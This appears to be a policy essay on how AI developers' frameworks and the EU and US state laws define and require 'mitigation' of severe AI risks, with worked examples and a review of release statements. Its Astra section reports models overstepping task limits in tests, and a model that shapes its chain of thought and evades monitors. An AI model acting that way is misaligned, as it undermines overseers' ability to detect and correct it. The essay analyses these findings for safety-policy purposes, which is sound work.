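Google also calls "proportionality" central to its decisions, and the word covers two ideas. The first is that greater dangers need stronger safeguards, which is ordinary good engineering. The second is that safety should be balanced with innovation, so a safeguard's effect on innovation can count against it. Google applies this second idea in its security advice for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but considers higher levels of security probably unwarranted, because society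 could adapt to a theft with automated defences and because more security would slow innovation. This may be the right decision, but "proportionate" here means that the extra protection was not worth the lost innovation.

### Anthropic's new policy

Until version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models at acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

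Version 3.0 (February 2026) ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Version 3.4 (July 2026) keeps the two lists side by side, and they differ more for some dangers than for others.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Does it expect to meet its recommendation for the industry? |
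|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections | Yes, without a guarantee |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | It does not say |
| Sabotage by misaligned models | Report on abilities, monitoring and risk | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Automated research | Security research, central logs, alignment tests, attacks on its own safeguards, published risk reports | It expects broadly to lead the industry, but guarantees no level of safety |

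The industry recommendation for new weapons and automated research would probably require security near the fourth of RAND's five levels, to stop very capable thieves. Anthropic's own plan for automated research includes ambitious projects to find ways to provide this security, but the company does not promise to have it in place before building the model.

Anthropic still promises to report a model's absolute risk, and to say when that risk is significant even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. In the example with five developers, it would have to report the 100 units as well as the 20. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, must also explain whether the benefits justify the absolute risk.

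Anthropic has also made it harder to use the marginal argument, which is that its own share of the industry's risk is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because of this argument, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report. When the marginal argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company, must also approve the report.

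These are good rules, and neither Google nor OpenAI has published an equivalent set. But they govern how Anthropic explains a risk and set no limit on its size. Under the old policy, the company would not release a model if its absolute risk was unacceptable. It can now release such a model if the required people approve the explanation of the risk.

Anthropic still makes some firm commitments to delay models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, depending on the competition. If it is about to have such a model and clearly no rival is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every rival at that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is the situation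 the company changed its policy to prepare for. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also said in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### Adjusting to a careless rival

OpenAI has a rule for that situation. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for the same kind of danger, but only after it has rigorously confirmed the facts. It must also meet three conditions:

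- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose the rival's model has no filter and causes a loss of 100 units, while OpenAI's filter stops 90 percent of attempts and leaves a loss of 10. OpenAI could weaken its filter until the loss reached 90 units and still be more protective than the rival, so the third condition rules out very little.

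The first condition could rule out more. The weaker filter adds 80 units of harm through OpenAI's model. But if 80 percent of the attackers the old filter blocked were already succeeding with the rival's model, 64 of those units would have occurred anyway, and total harm rises by 16. OpenAI does not say whether an increase of that size is "meaningful". The duty to acknowledge the change may be the most effective of the three, because a company would have to tell its customers and regulators that it had deliberately weakened a safeguard.

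### Eroding standards and lone pauses

The main objection to marginal baselines is that companies can all lower their standards together. Each company that relaxes its safeguards becomes a careless rival that the next can cite to justify relaxing its own. To see how large the effect might be in the invented example, suppose a filter stops 90 percent of attempts, and 80 percent of blocked attackers try another developer's model, choosing an unfiltered one if any is available.

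| Developers with a filter | Total expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| One | 482 |
| Four | 428 |
| All five | 144 |

In the last row, attackers go from one filtered model to the next until they succeed, give up or have tried all five. The first filter prevents only 18 units of harm because most of the attackers it blocks switch to another model. The fifth prevents 284 because no unfiltered model is left.

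If a filter costs 20 units a year, a developer that looks only at its own marginal effect will not install one, since it would spend 20 to prevent a loss of 18. If all five developers reason this way, the public loses 500 units, although together they could have spent 100 to prevent 356. The same problem arises when developers weaken filters they already have. If the four developers in the third row each weakened their filters as in the OpenAI example, each would add 16 units and the total would rise from 428 to 492, almost as high as with no filters at all, even though each of the four would still be more protective than the fifth.

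Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the same problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This argument is more about who builds the next generation of models than about where today's attackers go, so the table cannot show whether it is correct.

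The argument has force, but only if rivals keep going with worse safeguards and the careful developer's continued presence does more good than its models do harm. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Any developer, including the least careful one, can make the argument, because each can sincerely believe its rivals are worse.

Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that rivals always keep going when one developer pauses. OpenAI slowed its training in August. In September, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) quoted Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". A developer risks less by pausing if it expects others to slow down too. Still, OpenAI paused because of its own model and breach, and it soon released Astra, so its pause is weak evidence that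 it would wait months while a competitor fixed its safeguards.

People on both sides of this argument favour a common standard, so that no company has to guess what the others will do. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki wants company policies to become widely required minimum standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Anthropic also thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Google warns that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

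In the example, a rule requiring all five developers to install the filter would reduce the loss to 144 units. If one developer operated from a country without the rule, or had already published its model's weights, the loss would be 428 units.

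## What laws require when they require mitigation

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws about severe risks from the most capable models. All four laws use "mitigate" or "mitigation", but none defines it, so a developer has to work out from the duties each law imposes what it must do to comply.

If a law requires developers to describe their mitigations, a developer that has built a filter can comply by publishing an accurate account of it. If the law requires developers to apply their mitigations, the developer also has to switch the filter on. A law that requires a result is harder to satisfy, because the filter must reduce the risk below some limit. If the law requires the developer to follow its own framework, its obligations depend on what it promised there.

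### Europe's test for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk by probability and severity, much as ISO/IEC do. It sets different duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models.

High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending or policing, or as safety components in products such as machinery. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to take measures until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks it cannot remove, and inform or train the deployers. Guide 51 lists measures in nearly the same order. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance.

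The Act therefore requires a result, but it does not say how much risk is acceptable, and for most high-risk systems the provider decides. Suppose an applicant-ranking program wrongly rejects 3 percent of qualified people. The provider can sell it if it set its limit at 5 percent, but not if it set it at 2 percent. Setting the limit before the test at least stops a provider from choosing one to fit the result, and a national authority can later ask for the records and dispute the limit. Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it may not cover a danger that nobody knows how to reduce.

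Providers do not have to pass this test yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

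### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a different duty, which is to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. These are risks that can spread widely and seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the duty does not specify how much risk may remain. Going by the text alone, developers must apply measures that reduce the risk, but a reduction of either 5 or 95 percent would seem to be enough.

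The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes the duty more demanding. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while the others have to show that they comply by some other adequate means. A signatory undertakes to:

- define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable;
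- add a safety margin, in case tests have underestimated the model or attackers get around the safeguards;
- continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable;
- apply appropriate safeguards, such as filters, trained refusals or staged access, that hold up against attacks.

The Code therefore requires signatories to take measures and to achieve a result, but each signatory defines that result for itself. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on this chapter, with example language in some sections and placeholders in others.

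The size of the safety margin could determine whether a developer can go ahead. Suppose a developer considers a risk unacceptable once a model enables 20 percent of novices to complete a dangerous task in a trial, and its testers measure 16 percent. If more skilled testers usually raise such scores by a third, the true figure is about 21 percent and the developer should stop. If they usually raise them by a tenth, it is below 18 percent and the developer can go ahead. The Code requires an appropriate margin but does not specify its size. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* rightly treats a single round of capability tests as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", but it does not specify a size either.

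The same framework shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compliance with the Code. The Code requires every signatory to address four risks and asks for measurable tiers for each. OpenAI has published tiers for all of them except harmful manipulation, but it describes the published document as a "publicly available summary" of its European framework, so the full version may contain more.

The European Commission's AI Office receives the full versions. It can demand documents and test a model itself, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement role. From 2 August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

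### Three American statutes

The American laws follow what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". Most of their duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

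California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. They include applying mitigations, reviewing whether the mitigations are adequate before a release, and using third parties to assess how well the mitigations work. The law requires a company to do what its framework describes, but it does not set a level of acceptable risk or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Read literally, the law might allow a company to satisfy the item on third parties by writing that it decides case by case whether to use them, though the state's Attorney General could argue that this does not describe an approach.

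Another provision bars frontier developers of any size from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that calls a risk mitigated because it installed a filter it never tested might sincerely believe the claim but would have trouble showing that the belief was reasonable.

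SB 53 also addresses marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if the public can already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot disregard a danger on the ground that a rival's model gives the same help. The developer may still cite the rival's model when explaining why its own safeguards are adequate, because the law lets developers set the standard of adequacy in their frameworks.

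The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which applies from 1 January 2027, copies most of California's wording but requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements, so its rules could give "in detail" a specific meaning. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 went further and imposed a duty to reach a result, by prohibiting the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed an amendment that removed this duty.

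Illinois adopted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to have a framework starts a year later. The law's main innovation, an annual audit by an independent third party, also starts then. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied".

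| Law | What the developer must do | Who can check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Reach a result: remaining risk that it judges acceptable | Usually the provider first, then national authorities | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, systemic risk | Apply measures; Code signatories also reach a result they define | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
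| California | Describe its measures and keep to its own framework | Attorney General, with no routine inspection | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | The same, "in detail" | Attorney General and the new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois (framework from January 2028) | The same | Independent auditor every year, and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

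The state laws may not last in this form. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Developers write their own duties

All three states can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the framework's wording determines part of the company's legal duty. For example, a state can require a filter to stop 95 percent of attacks in a named test if the framework defines adequate mitigation that way, but not if it promises only "appropriate safeguards".

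Suppose two developers use the same filter, but one has made the first of these promises and the other has made the second. Attackers then find a new jailbreak that lowers the filter's score from 97 to 80 percent. The developer that named a figure has broken its framework and could face a fine. The other has probably done nothing unlawful, although its users face the same danger. A cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to remove the figure. The developer may do so if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statutes set no standard for an adequate justification.

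Until June 2026, xAI's framework required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries before release. Releasing a model that failed this test could have exposed the company to a fine under SB 53. xAI then dropped the condition, and the same release would now be much harder to challenge. The law gave xAI a reason to make this change, though the company may have had others.

But some pressures favour precision. Each state can also fine a developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a court might find that a vague framework does not comply. The European Code calls for measurable tiers, so a company that uses one document for both jurisdictions will have to include them. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, published by the Carnegie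 Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. That decision may determine whether the law favours precise promises or vague ones, because a developer gains little by leaving out figures if regulators insist on them.

### What counts as a violation

The statutes tie fines to the severity of the violation but do not specify how to count violations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a filter on every conversation, then leaves it off for 30 days and a million conversations. In California, the maximum fine would be $1 million if this counts as one violation, $30 million if each day counts separately, and $1 trillion if each conversation does, though no court is likely to accept that last figure.

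It is also unclear how far a developer has to depart from its framework before it can be fined. Illinois auditors will look for substantial compliance and report "material deviations", but the section on penalties refers only to a failure to comply. Leaving a filter off for ten minutes might breach the framework without being a material deviation. Frameworks also include goals that developers don't commit to meeting. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmaps "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and a state would struggle to fine a company for missing one.

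Under the American laws, a developer that causes a disaster despite following its framework faithfully would have to report the incident, but the disaster alone would not put it in breach of its framework. In this respect, the laws do not impose a duty to achieve a particular result. Victims cannot sue under these provisions because only an attorney general can seek the fines, though the statutes leave claims under other laws intact. The ban on misleading statements covers smaller frontier developers, but the fines for breaking it apply only to large ones.

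The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in the EU, 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. If delaying a model by a month would cost that developer $50 million in sales, a $1 million fine gives it little reason to wait. California's legislators cut their state's maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and New York reduced its limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A finding that a company had misled the public could hurt it more than the fine, particularly if customers or investors then sued.

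The state first has to learn of a violation, and in California that depends largely on luck. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues are more positive. They describe the approach as one that trusts companies to design their own safeguards and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies say about them. (One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives incident reports.)

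The advocacy group's description fits the text of the law better. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but the law does not let it inspect safeguards. Whistleblowers help, and developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law to the Attorney General, but this protection covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a filter is off may have to rely on more general laws for protection.

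An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. The California State Assembly explained in its analysis that the late date would give a young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. Illinois will start requiring audits in 2028, two years earlier than the California draft would have.

Even in Illinois, the auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and not whether that framework is strict enough. An auditor could correctly certify a company that followed a weak framework. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and the state is entitled only to the redacted version. Still, an auditor with full access could discover that a filter was off when the framework required it to be on.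 Nobody in California has a regular way to do that.

### Two frameworks in one company

Once developers could be fined for breaching their frameworks, they had to decide which document the law would apply to. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary and sets out what it considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no capability threshold, but does not list automated research as a risk, for which the voluntary policy does have a threshold.

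OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California law and its public summary for Europe. The company says it applies the relevant parts of the *Preparedness Framework* to specific legal obligations, though the older document "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a voluntary document and a legal one. OpenAI connects its two more closely. It says that together they describe its practices, and its legal document refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for details of how it approves releases. The voluntary documents could matter in court, because SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's voluntary policy both seem to fit that description, and the statute does not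 settle whether the companies have to comply with them too. An attorney general could argue that they do. A company would answer that it published one framework to satisfy the law and is legally required to comply only with that one.

When OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026, the duty to halt came from its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. Under the legal document, a model "may be approved for continued development" if its residual risk is acceptable, but there is no equally clear instruction to stop if it is not. Continuing work on Astra would have broken OpenAI's policy, but it is much less certain that it would also have broken California law.

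Whether a claim about catastrophic risk is true can also depend on the definition used. Suppose a developer announces that it has reduced catastrophic risk to a low level, but a cyberattack causing $2 billion in damage remains fairly likely. The claim could be true under Anthropic's voluntary policy, which reserves the term for harms such as existential threats, but false under SB 53's definition. SB 53's ban on misleading statements uses the statutory definition, so a company cannot narrow the ban by defining the term differently elsewhere, although its published definition might help it show good faith. The simplest remedy is for the developer to state in the announcement which definition it is using.

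Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework is useful because companies would write fewer ambitious sentences if each one could lead to a fine, and the public would then learn less about what developers think safety requires. But readers may mistake the voluntary policy for a legal promise. Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly". That is true of commitments in the compliance framework, where any material change needs a published justification. In February 2026, however, Anthropic revised its voluntary policy to give up its commitment to keep its own risks at acceptable levels. It explained the change publicly, but if only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, the law did not require it to do so.

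### The case for flexible duties

Legislators had good reasons for not writing technical requirements into these laws. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws while letting companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own methods. Anthropic similarly wants any federal law to avoid prescribing technical approaches that may soon make no sense.

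OpenAI's history supports them. If a legislature had copied the company's 2023 release test into law, developers might still have to run a test that OpenAI now considers flawed. A required score would also become outdated, since a filter that stops almost every attack in one year's test may fail against the next year's jailbreaks.

This is a strong argument for letting developers choose their safeguards and tests, but a weaker one for letting them leave out the limit they are using. A law could let a company pick any filter and test, and still require it to publish the score it considers sufficient before it sees the result. The EU already asks providers of high-risk systems to set their thresholds in advance, and New York's new office could probably ask for something similar by rule. A developer could revise its figure as the evidence changed, and the public would see when it did. To avoid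 punishing candour, regulators would have to demand a figure from every large developer and treat those that honestly miss theirs more leniently than those that refuse to name one.

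## What release announcements say has been mitigated

California's ban on misleading statements gives developers a legal reason to be careful about what they say when they release a model. Most people who hear about a new model read at most the launch post, which is an advertisement as well as a safety notice. The system card published with it has far more room to explain doubts; Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, is more than 200 pages long.

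This section examines eight statements from release announcements, each describing a safeguard on a particular model or the safeguard's effect. They cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including one pair with downloadable weights. Where a developer had made several suitable statements, the selection favours those that illustrate different meanings of "mitigated". It is not a survey. Six of the eight statements come from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's concerns a model older than Gemini 4, and the one about downloadable weights dates from 2025.

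Anthropic's two statements come from its launch posts, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's come from its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day it released GPT-6 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November. Google's statement is at the start of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The last two statements come from the cards for Grok 4.20 and gpt-oss.

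| Model and statement | Risk | Meaning of "mitigated" | Baseline | Evidence offered with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5: "made safe for general use" | Misuse, for example in hacking | Harm less likely, and the rest acceptable | Same model without safeguards | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | How much misuse gets through |
| Claude Fable 5.2: "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" | Misuse | Measures in place, and the rest acceptable | Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards | None in the sentence | How strong they are |
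| GPT-6 Astra: "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" | Misuse | Harm less likely | GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline tests, and attacks by staff and outsiders | How often attacks still succeed |
| GPT-6 Astra: "an additional layer of protection" | Model acts against instructions | Someone is watching | Same model without the monitor | Monitor covers all outside use with tools | How much it detects |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: "our strongest safeguards yet" | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI that improves itself | Measures in place | OpenAI's earlier safeguards | Descriptions and tests in the card | Whether the remaining risk fell |
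| Gemini 3.1 Pro: the card covers "mitigation approaches" | None named | Measures described | None | The card itself | Any effect on risk |
| Grok 4.20: violation rates of 0 to 2% in chat | Misuse | Harm less likely | None; an absolute rate | Test results | Agents, where one test gave 30% |
| gpt-oss: businesses "will need to implement extra safeguards" | Misuse and harmful output | Someone else must act | OpenAI's own products | Comparisons with o4-mini | Whether businesses do it |

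None of the eight statements claims that harm would be less severe if it happened, which fits the emphasis on likelihood in the developers' frameworks. Only the Grok 4.20 figures give a failure rate, and they cover the setting in which the model did best.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of system cards, proposes a useful test for such statements. An outside reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, the claim to the mitigation, and the mitigation to some account of residual risk. xAI's figures include the measured behaviour but not the residual risk, while Anthropic's sentence about Fable 5.2 mentions a mitigation but includes no measurement.

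In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* of November 2025, Google DeepMind estimated how much harm an attacker could do with the model's help, drawing on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It called the estimates "highly uncertain" and used them mainly to decide which scenarios to examine first. On its *Frontier safety* web page, Google DeepMind writes that it tests models "to ensure they meet our high standards for safety". The two statements are compatible, because a model can meet a standard while the harm it might cause remains uncertain, but someone who reads only the web page won't learn of that uncertainty.

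A table of claims also leaves out developers that make none. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the tests that seven companies had published by July 2025. It listed more than ten tests for biological and chemical dangers for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek's R1, a model with downloadable weights. Critics have no exaggerated claims to quote from a developer that publishes no tests, but its model may be more dangerous than one with a flawed model card.

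### "Made safe for general use"

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first "Mythos-class" model only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to everyone, describing it as a model "we've made safe for general use".

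Anthropic described a safeguard in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5 when a query touches on certain dangerous topics. An attacker who triggers it loses the help of the stronger model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted, so the claim that Fable 5 is safe depends on the safeguards around it. They address misuse but do little to reduce the chance that the model itself misbehaves. Anthropic acknowledged in the post that Fable 5 would have a similar level of alignment to Mythos 5.

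Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, which measures the inconvenience to users. If one session in 10,000 were a serious attempt at misuse, safeguards that triggered in 5 percent of sessions would trigger in 500 of those 10,000, and at least 499 of these would be false alarms. The rate would be 5 percent whether or not the safeguards caught the one real attempt.

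*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 exchanges a day, 20 of them dangerous. The new ones would block 150. If those 150 include all 20 dangerous exchanges, the change lets through 850 harmless exchanges and makes nobody less safe. If blocks on dangerous exchanges also fell by 85 percent, 17 of the 20 get through.

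Anthropic's decision to keep blocking the most worrying fields makes the better outcome more likely. But the phrase "safe for general use" fits either outcome, because it has no number attached. ISO/IEC's advice against using "safe" as a description applies here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a more careful standard for known biological and chemical weapons, that users should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the launch post had repeated this standard, readers would have known which harm Anthropic meant.

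### Two reasons for releasing Fable 5.2

In its November launch post, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.2's safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". The company's assessments of Fable 5.2 and its predecessor suggest that the release also depended on what the model could not do.

Anthropic calls its capability threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1, and the one for new weapons CB-2. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

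*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a similar assessment of the newer model, Mythos 5.2. Participants spent up to 16 hours on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that people working without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the results, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce results produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

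Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. The time saved rose from 8.4 to 15 days, but readers cannot tell whether the threshold is 20 days or 200. If the model's ideas became feasible, Anthropic's policy would call for wider protections. So if the current safeguards are enough, it is partly because the model is still poor at judging which ideas would work.

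The card for Fable 5.1 contains other unfavorable findings. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic also now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain. A launch post could mention this change in one sentence.

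Launch posts could follow the card's wording on jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This describes the result of a search and leaves open the possibility that a better attacker would succeed. No amount of testing could have supported the stronger claim that Fable 5.1 resists all critical jailbreaks.

### Astra's perfect score

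OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is the clearest case of a qualified finding turning into an unqualified claim. The Lithuanian version of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the smartest and best-aligned model in the world. It also reports that Astra went beyond its task in 0 percent of runs in one test, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI designed the test with the Hugging Face break-in in mind. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it oversteps its limits to complete it.

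Going from 48 percent to zero is a large improvement. The safety overview compares Astra only with OpenAI's own earlier models, and claims only that it "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". To show that Astra is the best-aligned model in the world, OpenAI would have to compare it with other companies' models.

On 9 September, OpenAI amended the alignment section of Astra's system card, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training but worse on an unfamiliar task.

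Even if the test were perfectly realistic, a score of zero would leave some risk. If a model oversteps in 1 percent of tasks, then

chance of no failure in 300 runs = 0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

If a model never overstepped in 300 test runs, that would be fairly strong evidence that its true rate of overstepping is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero. A model that oversteps in 0.5 percent of tasks would do so about 5,000 times in a million tasks. If a launch post gave the number of runs, readers could work out a similar upper limit on the rate.

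The safety overview also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This result is harder to interpret because OpenAI also found that Astra is more difficult to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

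The number of flags can halve without any change in behaviour. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehave in 100 tasks, and the monitor flags 80 of Sol's but only 40 of Astra's. The halving OpenAI reports probably reflects at least some real drop in misbehaviour. OpenAI's evidence indicates that Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to, and a monitor with access to the model's actions does not depend entirely on the model's reasoning. The count of flags would still be more convincing if OpenAI also reported the share of known misbehaviour that the monitor detects in each model.

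OpenAI deserves credit for listing the decline in monitorability as one of the overview's seven main points. On this finding, the short document matched the long one. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary, ranks OpenAI's claims by how believable they are. It puts the model's Critical hacking ability and reduced monitorability at the top, and doubts that all of the "better aligned" behaviour is good news. This order makes sense because a company has little reason to invent a finding that makes its product look worse.

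### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Developers can also apply safeguards before they know whether a model needs them. In August, OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. This was a precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as having a dangerous ability until the developer can show that it doesn't.

Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, and intended to mitigate risk through a "layered safety stack". In February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

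It makes sense for OpenAI to add safeguards before a model is proven dangerous, because safeguards on a harmless model cause some needless refusals, while a dangerous model without them may help attackers break into hospital computer systems. Tests of ability also tend to miss some of what a model can do, so waiting for proof means acting late.

But a precautionary classification is a statement about the model, and readers can easily mistake it for evidence about the safeguards. Suppose a developer sees a 30 percent chance that its model has a dangerous ability. With the ability, the model would cause an expected loss of 1,000 units a year before any safeguards, and without it only 10. Then

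expected loss before safeguards = 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 10 = 307 units.

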